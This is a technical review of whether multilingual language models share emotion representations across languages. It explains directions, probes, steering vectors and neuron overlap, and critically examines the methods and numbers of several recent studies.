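# Shared and Language-Specific Emotion Representations in Multilingual Language Models

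## What it means for languages to share an emotion representation

Multilingual language models process and generate text in many languages with a single set of weights. Their internal activations vary measurably with the emotion in a text, for example between a sentence about a wedding and one about a funeral. Most of this work began with English. Suppose one direction in a model's activations separates happy English sentences from sad ones. The question is then whether the same direction separates happy from sad sentences in Hausa, a West African language with little text in most models' training data.

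In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) point out that in a model with a strong bias towards English, a sentiment vector taken from English could lie at right angles to whatever represents sentiment in Hausa or Javanese. Moving the activations along that vector would then not change the sentiment of Hausa text. This matters in practice because most languages have few or no sentences with sentiment labels, and a tool built on English data can fill the gap only if the languages have enough in common inside the model. These methods examine how models represent emotion concepts and have no bearing on whether a model feels anything.

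### Hidden states, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. Researchers usually average the hidden states of a sentence's tokens to get one vector for the whole sentence. The average of these vectors over all texts with the same label, such as "sad", is the centroid of that label.

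An emotion direction is a direction in hidden-state space along which activations differ when the emotion in the text differs. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average hidden state of sad sentences from the average hidden state of happy ones. Another way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in the hidden state and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the hidden states contain information about emotion in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

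One direction is enough to contrast two labels, but a larger set of emotions needs several, which together make up an emotion subspace. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) extracted such a subspace from neutral sentences that had versions in several emotions, so that mainly emotion varied. They subtracted the mean from the hidden states and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Psychologists have long described human emotions in a similarly small space, with axes for valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much control it involves). According to *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), valence and arousal also underlie the emotion spaces of two multilingual models from the Gemma and Llama families. Sentiment, which is studied most often, is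 valence reduced to positive or negative.

Some researchers look at single neurons instead of directions. An emotion neuron is one whose activation distinguishes one emotion from the others. Reichman and his co-authors treated each neuron as a threshold detector and counted it as selective if it separated one emotion from the rest with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Probes and neuron scores describe activations without changing them. Steering changes them. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, write the operation as

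h ← h + γv

where h is the hidden state, v is the steering vector and γ sets the strength. The vector might be the hidden state for "love" minus the hidden state for "hate". If the output becomes more loving when v goes in, the direction has a causal effect on what the model writes.

Researchers worked out much of this picture on English before they turned to other languages. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models trained mainly on English text. They used five methods to fit a sentiment direction to adjectives in template film reviews. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five resulting directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction had a similarity close to 0 with all five.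 Removing the sentiment direction also changed the models' behaviour, eliminating 76% of above-chance accuracy in classifying real film reviews.

In the same work, a direction fitted to 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also gave sensible-looking scores on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. Tigges and colleagues presented this as an illustration and cautioned that such inspection cannot replace statistical tests. A single direction may also be too simple to represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the vector for one concept can change with the data and the probe's training, which is a reason to treat the concept as a subspace.

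### Shared and language-specific parts

The question about Hausa becomes more exact if the average hidden state for each combination of language and emotion is a sum of four parts:

h(language, emotion) = m + u(language) + b(emotion) + g(language, emotion)

The baseline m is the average over all languages and emotions. The language term u is an offset that applies to every emotion in a given language. The emotion term b is the shift that an emotion produces equally in every language. The interaction term g is whatever remains. If sadness shifts the activations for Hausa in a way that it does not for other languages, that extra shift belongs to g. To make the split unique, the u terms sum to zero over languages, the b terms sum to zero over emotions, and the g terms sum to zero over languages for each emotion and over emotions for each language.

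In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) hypothesized that a sentence vector is the sum of a component that identifies the language and a component that carries the meaning. Schut and colleagues tried a similar split on facts, treating the hidden state for "capital of Canada" as an Ottawa part plus an English part. The version with an interaction term comes from *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, in which Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) fitted it, with an additional noise term, to the rates at which neurons fire in models that process speech. This report adapts it to the hidden states of text models without changing the algebra, and one weakness remains. When each language has only one collection of data, as in the speech study, u and g also absorb any difference between the collections, such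 as whether the speakers were acting.

Subtracting the sad average from the happy average within one language gives that language's emotion direction:

h(language, happy) − h(language, sad) = [b(happy) − b(sad)] + [g(language, happy) − g(language, sad)]

Both m and u have dropped out, so only g can make the emotion directions of two languages differ, however far apart the languages lie in the model. The natural summary is the invariant share, the fraction of emotion-related variation that is the same in every language tested. It is calculated as the variance of b divided by the combined variance of b and g. Zhao and colleagues put it between 0.30 and 0.59 for the most emotion-selective neurons of four speech models.

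A large u can be mistaken for a large g, and u is often large. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran parallel European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, about 99% of the sentences lay closest to the centroid of their own language. They conclude that language identity is a major organising factor throughout the model, which challenges the common view that the middle layers are language-neutral. However, this finding is about the positions of sentences, so happy and sad could still differ in exactly the same way in all three languages.

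Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, provide evidence that much of the separation is an offset. They compared 88 languages in XLM-R, a model trained to fill in masked words in 100 languages, and found that the regions the languages occupy in the middle layers are similar once each language's mean is subtracted. The offset also affects which language the model predicts. Shifting hidden states from one language's mean to another's and projecting them onto the second language's subspace raised the share of predicted tokens from the second language from 10% to 47%. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that adding one average-difference vector per language to English examples improved performance in 19 languages, in every combination of model and dataset.

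Languages differ by more than an offset in their representations. Libovický and his co-authors trained a classifier on multilingual BERT's hidden states to identify which of 73 languages a sentence came from. Its accuracy was 96.0% on the original vectors and 85.3% after they subtracted each language's centroid, still far above the little more than 1% expected by chance. The experiment does not show whether the remaining differences have anything to do with emotion.

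### Three hypotheses

Schut and her co-authors set out three accounts of how a multilingual model might operate, and all three carry over to emotion.

On the first account, the model has a language-neutral space. It represents sadness the same way in every language, so b carries nearly all the emotional information and g is small.

On the second account, the model maps text in other languages towards the representations it has formed for English, or for whichever language dominates the training data. Here g may also be small, since the common code is in effect the English one. Asymmetry between languages would reveal this arrangement. Probes and vectors taken from English should transfer better than those taken from any other language, and g should be larger for languages that the model maps poorly onto English.

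On the third account, the codes are largely separate and g dominates. The model has learned how happy and sad differ in Hausa more or less independently of how they differ in English.

| Hypothesis | Probes | Neurons | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-neutral space | With language offsets removed, a probe trained on any language works about equally well on the others | Searches in different languages turn up mostly the same emotion neurons | Vectors from any language work about equally well |
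| English-centred space | Probes trained on English transfer best, and do worst on languages that the model maps poorly onto English | Each language shares more emotion neurons with English than with other languages | English vectors match or outperform vectors from the target language |
| Largely separate codes | Probes fall to around chance outside their own language | Overlap is little higher than chance | Vectors work only in the language they come from |

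Schut and colleagues use the steering prediction in the first row to test for a universal space. None of the predictions is a conclusive test, since a probe or a vector can also fail because its training data were poor or because the model barely handles the language.

The language-neutral and English-centred accounts are particularly hard to tell apart. As Martins and Dunn describe the dispute, some researchers hold that models convert their input into English in the middle layers and reason there. Others hold that these layers contain abstract concepts, and that the concept space leans towards English because the training data did. The logit lens, a method for turning intermediate hidden states into word predictions, reveals English words in the middle layers, but this is compatible with both views. *Shared Doubt* (2026) finds no consensus on the issue.

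A model may also combine the three. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes how a Llama model with 8 billion parameters represented sentences in five languages. Each language occupied a separate region in the early layers. Towards the middle layers, the regions converged on a shared space centred on English, although Japanese and Korean did not converge fully. The evidence for this pattern is a plot of the two main axes of variation, which leaves out most of what the hidden states contain. Still, it illustrates how one model could have separate codes in one layer and a common code in another, or treat a close relative of English differently from Korean.

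### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two coordinates. Happy English sentences sit at (2, 0) and sad ones at (−2, 0). A probe trained on English needs only the first coordinate, classifying a sentence as happy if it is above 0 and sad if it is below.

In language B, happy sentences are at (5, 0) and sad ones at (1, 0). Both have a positive first coordinate, so the English probe labels both of them happy and does no better than chance. The step from sad to happy is (4, 0) in both languages, so only the threshold is wrong for B. The mean of language B is (3, 0), and subtracting it puts happy at (2, 0) and sad at (−2, 0), where they are in English. In the decomposition, m is (1.5, 0), u is (−1.5, 0) for English and (1.5, 0) for B, b is (2, 0) for happy and (−2, 0) for sad, and g is zero throughout.

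Libovický and colleagues proposed this repair, known as centring, for multilingual sentence vectors in general, and *SHIFT* (2026) still uses it as a baseline in work on multilingual search. Centring requires no translations or emotion labels, but it does require a fair sample of text. If all the available text in B were happy, the mean would be (5, 0), and centring would move the happy sentences onto the threshold. Steering does not need centring, because adding the English vector (4, 0) to a sad B sentence at (1, 0) moves it to (5, 0), the position of a happy one.

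If language B stays centred but its emotion direction turns by 60 degrees, happy moves to about (1, 1.73) and sad to about (−1, −1.73). The two are still 4 units apart, but an English step of length 4 now moves a B sentence only 4 × cos 60° = 2 units along B's own axis. A sad sentence therefore gets only halfway to happy, and it also drifts about 3.5 units sideways, in a direction unrelated to happy or sad in B. Doubling the strength of the vector would cover the full distance along B's axis but would also double the drift, and a hidden state far from anything the model normally produces can lead to incoherent text.

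The turn affects the English probe much less. The first coordinates of the two B groups are 1 and −1, so the probe labels both correctly. Each group is now half as far from the threshold as before, which would reduce accuracy somewhat with real, noisy data, but the probe can still score high on B when the direction has turned by 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, the English probe and the English vector would both be useless.

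A search for neurons can miss this sharing. If the two coordinates are treated as two neurons, the one that responds most strongly to the difference between happy and sad is the first in English and the second in the rotated language B. The Jaccard similarity of the two selections (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) is therefore 0. But the decomposition gives happy a shared component b of about (1.5, 0.87) and a language-specific component g of about (0.5, −0.87) in English, with the signs of g reversed in B. Their squared lengths are 3 and 1, so three quarters of the emotion-related variation is common to both languages. Real emotion directions can produce the same discrepancy because they may spread over many units, as the sentiment directions of Tigges and his co-authors did.

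With more than two emotions, happy and sad might line up across languages while anger and fear do not. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) argues that, in models that process images and text, the successful transfer of individual probes or steering vectors does not establish that a group of related concepts has kept its internal geometry.

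Sixty degrees is arbitrary, and the rotation in a real model could be much smaller. In layers six to eleven of XLM-R, Chang and colleagues found that the average difference between two centred language subspaces was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. If emotion directions rotated that little, a step along the English direction would lose less than 1% of its effect in the other language. But these subspaces typically had more than 300 dimensions and covered everything that varies in a language, from grammar to topic. An emotion direction could rotate a lot within such a subspace without changing the subspace, so researchers have to measure the angle for emotion itself.

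## Comparing emotion directions and transferring probes between languages

Researchers can directly test how much of an emotion representation two languages share by extracting it from each language separately and comparing the results, or by training a probe on one language and testing it on the other. Earlier work on classification gave mixed results. As Reichman and colleagues recount, in 2022 Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy found that models could classify emotions well in languages for which they had no labelled examples, while De Bruyne and colleagues found that some languages needed their own tuning. Neither result shows what happens inside the model. Comparing hidden states can, but the offset between languages, the choice of texts and the scoring method all affect the outcome, and each can make a shared emotion direction appear where there is none or hide one that exists.

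### An emotion subspace from rewritten sentences

Reichman and his co-authors, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, built their emotion subspace from English rewrites of neutral sentences. They stacked the sentence vectors from a given layer into a matrix H with one row per sentence, subtracted the mean vector h̄ from each row and used singular value decomposition to split the result into three factors:

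H − h̄ = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the sentences vary along them. Σ contains the amount of variation along each direction, and U contains the relative positions of the sentences. The first k columns of V, written Vₖ, span a k-dimensional subspace in which a new sentence with vector h has coordinates (h − h̄)Vₖ. Comparisons inside the subspace used k = 50.

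This calculation does not use emotion labels, so it picks out emotion only if emotion is the largest source of variation. But the underlying neutral sentences also differ in topic, and subtracting one overall mean does not remove those differences. It would be cleaner to subtract the mean of all rewrites of the same sentence from each rewrite, leaving only what changes with the emotion.

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the first direction resembles valence, with anger and fear at one end and happiness, surprise and excitement at the other. The second direction resembles dominance, and the fourth may correspond to arousal. The order of the emotions along the first direction is similar across layers, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

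Reichman and colleagues then compared this English reference with eight collections of human-written text. Three are entirely in English (Reddit comments, tweets and news headlines), and a fourth, EmoEvent, contains tweets in English and Spanish. The others are German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, and French texts for children. Their abstract mentions five languages, but the collections cover English and five others.

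Language and genre therefore vary together. If emotions look different in the German and English data, the reason could be the language, or it could be that the German text comes from plays that are two centuries old. Only EmoEvent has the same kind of text in two languages.

The table gives the main results, with English before the slash and the other languages after it. OLMo 2 is a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Ministral is a model from the French company Mistral. Instruct versions have had extra training in following instructions.

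| Model | Centroid cosine | Stress-2 | Average distortion | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.78 / 1.01 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 base | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 1.46 / 1.35 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.43 | high in 47% / 51% of layers | 0.47 / 0.45 |
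| Ministral 8B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 1.11 / 1.18 | 0.39 / 0.45 |

### The centring problem

The centroid cosine is the cosine similarity between two average hidden states, for example those of happy Italian comments and happy synthetic sentences. Averaged over emotions and layers, it lies between 0.83 and 0.94. English and the other languages differ by at most 0.01 in four of the five models and by 0.05 in the fifth, the base version of OLMo 2. Reichman and colleagues conclude that the models represent emotion almost equally faithfully in all the languages.

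A cosine can be this high even if the emotions do not match at all. Suppose the happy centroid of the synthetic set is at (10, 1). The first coordinate stands for whatever all sentences have in common, and only the second depends on emotion. In another language the happy centroid is at (10, −1), so happiness has exactly the opposite effect. The cosine between the two is

(10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

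Nearly all of this similarity comes from the first coordinate. If the mean of each dataset is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine falls to −1. In the decomposition, uncentred centroids contain m and u as well as b and g, and a large m makes any two of them look alike.

The researchers centred the synthetic data before the singular value decomposition. They do not state whether they also centred the human-written datasets before taking cosines or, if so, which mean they subtracted. Subtracting the synthetic mean from Italian comments would not remove the offset between the two datasets.

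If the study centred each dataset on its own mean, an average cosine of around 0.9 would be strong evidence for a shared representation. If it did not, the score could be almost meaningless. Comparing mismatched emotions would help settle this. If happy Italian comments also had a cosine of 0.9 with *sad* synthetic sentences, the score would have little to do with happiness. The cosine for text with little emotion would be another useful check. The study includes such a control, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, but gives no cosine for it.

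In Llama, the cosine is about 0.1 higher in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version, both for English and for the other languages. Reichman and colleagues interpret this as closer alignment with the synthetic emotion space, but the cosines are uncentred, so a larger component common to all text would also raise them.

Even with correct centring, the averages would not measure how similar the German and Hindi directions are, for example, because the reference is always synthetic English. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the English direction are each about 26 degrees from it, so they could be up to 52 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.62. If their deviations from the English direction were unrelated, the cosine between them would be about 0.81.

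### Distances between sentences

Stress and distortion test whether two spaces have the same layout as well as similar directions. The researchers matched sentences from a human-written dataset with synthetic sentences that had the same emotion label. They then checked whether the distance D between two sentences in one space was similar to the distance D′ between their partners in the other. Stress-2 adds up the squared discrepancies and divides them by the squared distances:

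Stress-2 = Σ(D − D′)² / ΣD²

It is 0 if all distances match. Average distortion is the mean ratio of the two distances, which is 1 if they match. Ratios above and below 1 can cancel out in the average, so a value of 1 does not guarantee that the layouts are the same.

The instruct version of OLMo 2 has cosines of around 0.9, yet its distances are highly distorted in about half of its layers. This is partly because cosines don't depend on length. Suppose happy and sad are at (10, 1) and (10, −1) in one dataset and at (10, 3) and (10, −3) in another. The cosine for each emotion is about 0.98, and after centring it is exactly 1, but the distance between the two emotions has tripled. Individual sentences can also move a lot without changing their centroid. Reichman and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and restrict their claim to the directional organisation of the emotion subspace.

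Stress-2 is slightly higher for the other languages than for English in four models and equal in the fifth. The absolute values are hard to interpret because matched sentences share only a label, so their distances would differ somewhat even if a model represented emotion identically in both datasets. In the instruct version of Llama, the German plays (0.29) and the English headlines (0.36) fit the emotion space no better by this measure than the mathematical word problems of the GSM8K control (0.28).

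Average distortion separates the control, GSM8K, more clearly from the emotional sets. It was 29 for GSM8K and between 0.52 and 1.04 for five of the nine emotional sets (counting the two halves of EmoEvent separately). For the other four, the researchers reported only the percentage of layers with high distortion, which ranged from 40% to 71%. The averages in the table match the means of only the sets with a reported value, so the nearly perfect 1.01 for non-English text in this model covers Spanish, Hindi and French but leaves out German and Italian, where distortion was high in 71% and 46% of the layers.

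Genre seems to matter more than language in these results. In the same model, the English and Spanish halves of EmoEvent have a Stress-2 of 0.17 and 0.19, while the four English sets range from 0.17 to 0.36. In Ministral, the gap between English and Spanish tweets is wider (0.18 and 0.25), but the English sets differ from one another by almost as much.

Restricting the comparison to the 50-dimensional emotion subspace made the fit worse. Average Stress-2 rose from 0.17 to 0.35 in the base version of Llama, and it also rose in the other models. The researchers attribute this to compression, which itself distorts distances. Still, if the subspace isolated emotion and emotion were what the datasets shared, the fit might have been better there than in the full hidden states.

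### Why a fitted map is weaker evidence

Reichman and colleagues also looked for a matrix W that turns human-written activations Y into synthetic activations X as accurately as possible:

W* = argmin ‖YW − X‖²

The remaining error was similar for English and the other languages. In the instruct version of Llama, for example, it was 0.93 for English and 0.89 for the others. The researchers interpret low error as a sign that the synthetic space reflects transferable emotional encodings.

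An alignment between two languages can fit well even when their emotion directions are entirely different. Suppose happy and sad are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in English and at (0, 2) and (0, −2) in another language. The emotion directions are at right angles, so an English probe or steering vector doesn't work in the other language. But rotating the plane by 90 degrees maps the second language exactly onto English. The fit shows that both languages distinguish the emotions linearly, but not that they use the same direction, which probes and steering vectors need in order to transfer.

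The reported size of W does not help to rule this out. The researchers give its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has the same Frobenius norm as one that rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

The map is also very flexible. In 50 dimensions, W has 2,500 entries, enough to send nine linearly independent emotion centroids to any nine positions. The paired sentences share only their emotion label, so the fit uses label information. Fitting the map to some emotions and testing it on others would be much more convincing, as would fitting it to translations without labels.

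### Probe accuracy and its baseline

On average, linear probes assigned the correct emotion to between 39% and 47% of the human-written texts. Accuracy was higher for English in two models and lower in three. Reichman and colleagues describe the accuracy as above chance but do not specify the chance level. If the probes used the same nine emotion labels as the steering experiment, and all nine were equally common, random guessing would be correct 11% of the time. Real datasets are rarely so balanced. If 40% of the texts were neutral, a probe that labelled every text "neutral" would score 40%.

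On both the English and Spanish halves of EmoEvent, four of the five models score 0.11, or about one in nine, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Only the base version of Llama does well, scoring 0.55 on the English tweets and 0.50 on the Spanish ones. The low scores are more likely due to mismatched labels or some other processing error than to a lack of readable information about emotion in the models, since the instruct version of Llama scores 0.58 on a different set of English tweets.

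Without EmoEvent, the averages for the four affected models rise to between 0.48 and 0.58 for English and to 0.53 or 0.54 for the other languages. English is then ahead in both versions of OLMo 2 and behind in the instruct version of Llama and in Ministral. EmoEvent is the only dataset that holds genre roughly constant, but its only usable result is from the base version of Llama. In that result, English is five percentage points ahead of Spanish, which is well within the reported variation.

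It is also unclear whether any probe was tested in a language it was not trained on. In the methods section, the researchers write that they trained classifiers on activations in the synthetic subspace and evaluated them on human-written datasets. Elsewhere they write that all probes used only human-written data, and in the conclusion that probes trained in one domain generalise well to others. A probe's success on Italian comments would demonstrate transfer between languages if it was trained on synthetic English, but would show only that emotion in Italian is linearly readable if it was trained on Italian comments.

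Average accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.39 in the 50-dimensional subspace, compared with 0.42 to 0.46 in the full hidden states. Directions from English rewrites thus preserve much of the information that makes emotion readable in the human-written datasets. But 50 dimensions can also hold a lot of information besides emotion, and a random 50-dimensional projection might preserve some of the same information. Comparing the emotion subspace with a random projection would show how much of the result depends on the emotion subspace.

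Reichman and colleagues limit their claim of universality to languages and styles that are reasonably well represented in the training data. They found somewhat more distortion in the old German plays and in Hindi, although results for both remained above chance.

### Probe transfer with parallel text

*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner transfer experiment, on a property other than emotion. It tested whether a model's hidden states reveal that a question has a false premise, as in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" (OpenAI released it). Human annotators wrote a counterpart with the opposite premise for every question. GPT-4o then translated the questions from English into seven other languages, including Chinese, Thai, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations, so topic and genre were the same in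 all eight languages.

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each language and layer and tested it on all the languages. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst in layer 3 and best in layer 19. Even in layer 19, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. But Khmer probes performed consistently across languages. The researchers infer that high-resource languages contain the features that matter in low-resource languages, but not vice versa.

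This asymmetry is the opposite of what a simple English-centred account predicts, since English probes should then transfer best. It is also weaker evidence about directions than it seems, because noise alone can produce it. Suppose the two kinds of question lie at 2 and −2 along an axis in English and at 1 and −1 along the same axis in Khmer, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in both languages. A probe trained on either language places its threshold at 0 and classifies about 98% of English questions and 84% of Khmer questions correctly. Transfer therefore looks much worse from English to Khmer than from Khmer to English, even though both languages use the same direction. Comparing an English probe with a Khmer probe on Khmer questions gives a fairer measure of what is lost in transfer. The same applies to emotion probes in low-resource languages.

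Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of improving the transfer. They first shifted the mean of one language onto the mean of the other, which is equivalent to centring both. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, so a large part of the problem was an offset. They also tried a linear map, which brought accuracy close to what probes achieved in their own language. This map is better evidence than the one in the emotion study because the researchers fitted it to pairs of translated questions without using the true-or-false labels, then applied it to questions not used in the fit. Centring alone did not recover all the lost accuracy, which suggests that the directions were not identical. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to differences in orientation and uneven stretching along different dimensions.

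After mapping, Khmer probes worked better on other languages than on Khmer. Noisier Khmer representations would explain this. Xiao and colleagues propose instead that mapping a high-resource language into the Khmer space filters out irrelevant detail. Capturing 95% of the variation takes 116 dimensions for the English representations and 103 for the Khmer ones. Mapping English into the Khmer space reduced the English figure to 87. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

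In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, probes from other languages sometimes worked better than English ones. The highest accuracy for Thai and Malay came from mapping the questions into the Chinese space and applying a Chinese probe. For Khmer, the best probe was Malay, and for Lao it was Thai. Qwen comes from a Chinese developer, so if the model uses a dominant language as its reference, that language may as easily be Chinese as English.

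Training can also change the alignment between languages. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on questions translated from Khmer into English raised average probe accuracy across languages by 2.3 percentage points in the best layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on language pairs such as Lao and English improved accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10%.

Xiao and colleagues also found signs that the models did not fully use information that probes could read from their hidden states. In Vietnamese, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B handled only 20% of false-premise questions correctly, but this rose to 44% with a hint that the premise might be false.

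It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to emotion. Translation rarely changes whether a premise is false, but it can easily make a sentence sound angrier or more polite.

### A valence axis from nine stories

A small experiment on valence did test transfer between languages. It appears in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about similarities between language models and brain recordings. The researchers wrote nine very short English stories, one for each of nine categories, including joy, tenderness, anger and neutral. In the anger story, a driver cuts you off in heavy traffic and laughs.

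A language model produced 50 paraphrases of each story. The researchers took the hidden state of each paraphrase's last token in the second-to-last layer and averaged these states within each category to get nine centroids. They subtracted the mean of the centroids from each one, then used the direction along which the centroids varied most as their valence axis, with joy on the positive side.

To test the axis, the researchers measured where sentences from film reviews fell along it. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence lies further towards the positive end than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5. With Qwen3-4B, a newer Alibaba model, the English axis reached 0.83 without any sentiment labels. When the researchers replaced the content words in the stories with invented words, the AUC dropped to about 0.52, which suggests that the axis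 depends on what the stories mean.

For the multilingual test, Radwan and colleagues machine-translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian, extracted a new axis from each set and applied it to the same English film reviews. With Qwen3-4B, transfer to English fell to chance. With mT0-base, a much smaller multilingual model, the axes from all three languages did better than the English baseline. They attribute Qwen's failure to a bias towards English.

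A shift in the threshold cannot explain the failure. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the offset of language B reduces the English probe's accuracy to chance, but its AUC is 1. The axis also comes from centred centroids, and centring removes the average difference between Japanese and English.

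The valence directions may therefore have been nearly perpendicular in Qwen3-4B, as the separate-codes account predicts. Alternatively, the Japanese axis may not have represented valence at all. The largest difference between nine stories could be something else, such as whether someone is in danger or whether the scene involves strangers. Even in English, the main axis accounted for only 41% to 58% of the variation between the centroids across 14 models. A test of the Japanese axis on Japanese reviews is missing. If the axis failed there too, the problem would be the axis, not the transfer.

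The choice of layer could also have contributed. The second-to-last layer is close to where Qwen predicts the next word, which is normally in the language of the story. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer in a related Qwen model peaked in the middle to upper layers and declined in the last ones, so a Japanese axis from a middle layer might have worked better. mT0-base, unlike Qwen, has a separate encoder for reading text. Its developers had also fine-tuned it on many tasks to improve generalisation across languages. Comparing the two models therefore does not isolate the effect of an English bias.

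### How far apart are the axes?

Radwan and colleagues also compared valence axes directly, using Spanish and French versions of the stories. They do not name the model they used for this comparison.

| Pair | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 0.47 | 62° |
| English and French | 0.16 | 81° |
| Spanish and French | 0.46 | 63° |

In a space with 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.03 of zero. By that standard, even the English and French directions are related, although directions taken from real hidden states can be similar for reasons unrelated to valence. The overlap is still small, since a step along the English direction would move a French text only 16% as far along the French direction.

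These cosines also give a rough estimate of the invariant share. Each axis has a length of 1. If b is the average of the three axes and g is what remains of each, the share of the squared length that belongs to b is

(3 + 2 × (0.47 + 0.16 + 0.46)) / 9 ≈ 0.58

About 58% would therefore be common to the three languages and 42% language-specific. This is near the top of the range that Zhao and colleagues found in speech models. However, three unrelated axes would produce a share of 33%, because every axis contributes to the average, so the true degree of sharing is probably lower than 58%.

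Some of the difference between the axes could be sampling error. Radwan and colleagues give no margin of error for the cosines, and each axis depends on nine centroids. More paraphrases make each centroid more reliable, but they do not add new situations. In English, increasing the number of paraphrases per story from one to fifty raised the AUC from 0.74 to about 0.83. The researchers also tried alternative English prompts, and the test items' positions along the resulting axes had an average correlation above 0.93. However, two directions can rank a few dozen items in nearly the same order and still be far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two axes from different sets of English stories would be more relevant. If it were around 0.5, the cosine of 0.47 between English and Spanish would be about as high as the method allows.

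The same procedure worked badly for arousal. The English arousal axis hardly worked even on English text. On one collection of sentences with human ratings, its correlation with arousal was between 0.01 and 0.06, while the valence axis had a correlation of 0.49 with valence. Arousal axes from different languages were almost at right angles to each other, but this may be because the axes have little to do with arousal, so it is weak evidence that languages share valence but not arousal.

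Finally, a single axis may be too narrow for comparing languages. Radwan and colleagues trained a probe on the full hidden states of Qwen3-4B, and it reached an AUC of 0.909 on the English film reviews. When they removed the valence axis and retrained the probe, the AUC was 0.907, so nearly all the information about sentiment was also available along other directions. English and French could therefore share most of a sentiment subspace even though the nine stories yield a different direction within it for each language.

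## Overlap of emotion neurons between languages

Emotion directions and probes combine many neurons, while studies of emotion neurons examine them individually. Two studies from 2026 compared emotion neurons across languages, one in a text classifier and the other in models that process speech. Both found more sharing than would be likely by chance, along with many neurons that seemed to respond to an emotion in only one language. It is hard to say how many of these are truly specific to one language, because a search for individual neurons can miss what languages share, as in the two-dimensional example.

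### A text classifier in four languages

Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, studied XLM-R after fine-tuning it to classify English tweets as neutral, joy, love, anger, fear or sadness. They then gave the model tweets in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. They recorded the 768 activations in the second-to-last layer for the special token that the classifier reads, and treated each one as a neuron. Within each language, they rescaled every neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged it over all tweets with the same label. Setting each neuron's mean to 0 in every language removes most of the offset between languages.

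The averages for the same emotion were similar across languages. The rank correlation was 0.94 for Dutch and Slovenian, 0.90 for Dutch and Japanese, 0.84 for Arabic and Slovenian, and 0.77 for Arabic and Dutch. Singh and colleagues attribute the Dutch-Slovenian correlation to the two languages being related, and suggest that the Dutch-Japanese correlation reflects the large amount of Dutch and Japanese text in XLM-R's training data. These two explanations could fit almost any ranking of so few pairs.

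After centring, each average consists of a shared part b and a language-specific part g. If the g parts of two languages are unrelated and similar in size, the correlation between the two averages roughly equals the invariant share. Taken at face value, these correlations would mean that the languages share at least three quarters of the emotion-related variation.

The researchers also classified neurons as "polyglot" if their average activation for an emotion was above 0.5 in all four languages, and "monolingual" if they were highly active in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot and 35% were monolingual. Singh and colleagues describe the rest as weakly active, although the definitions don't cover neurons that are active in two or three languages. Slovenian had only 13 monolingual neurons, compared with 98 for Japanese and 111 for Arabic. Polyglot neurons were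 common for fear and joy and rarer for love, which the researchers link to psychological evidence that basic emotions vary less between cultures.

### Weaknesses of the classifier study

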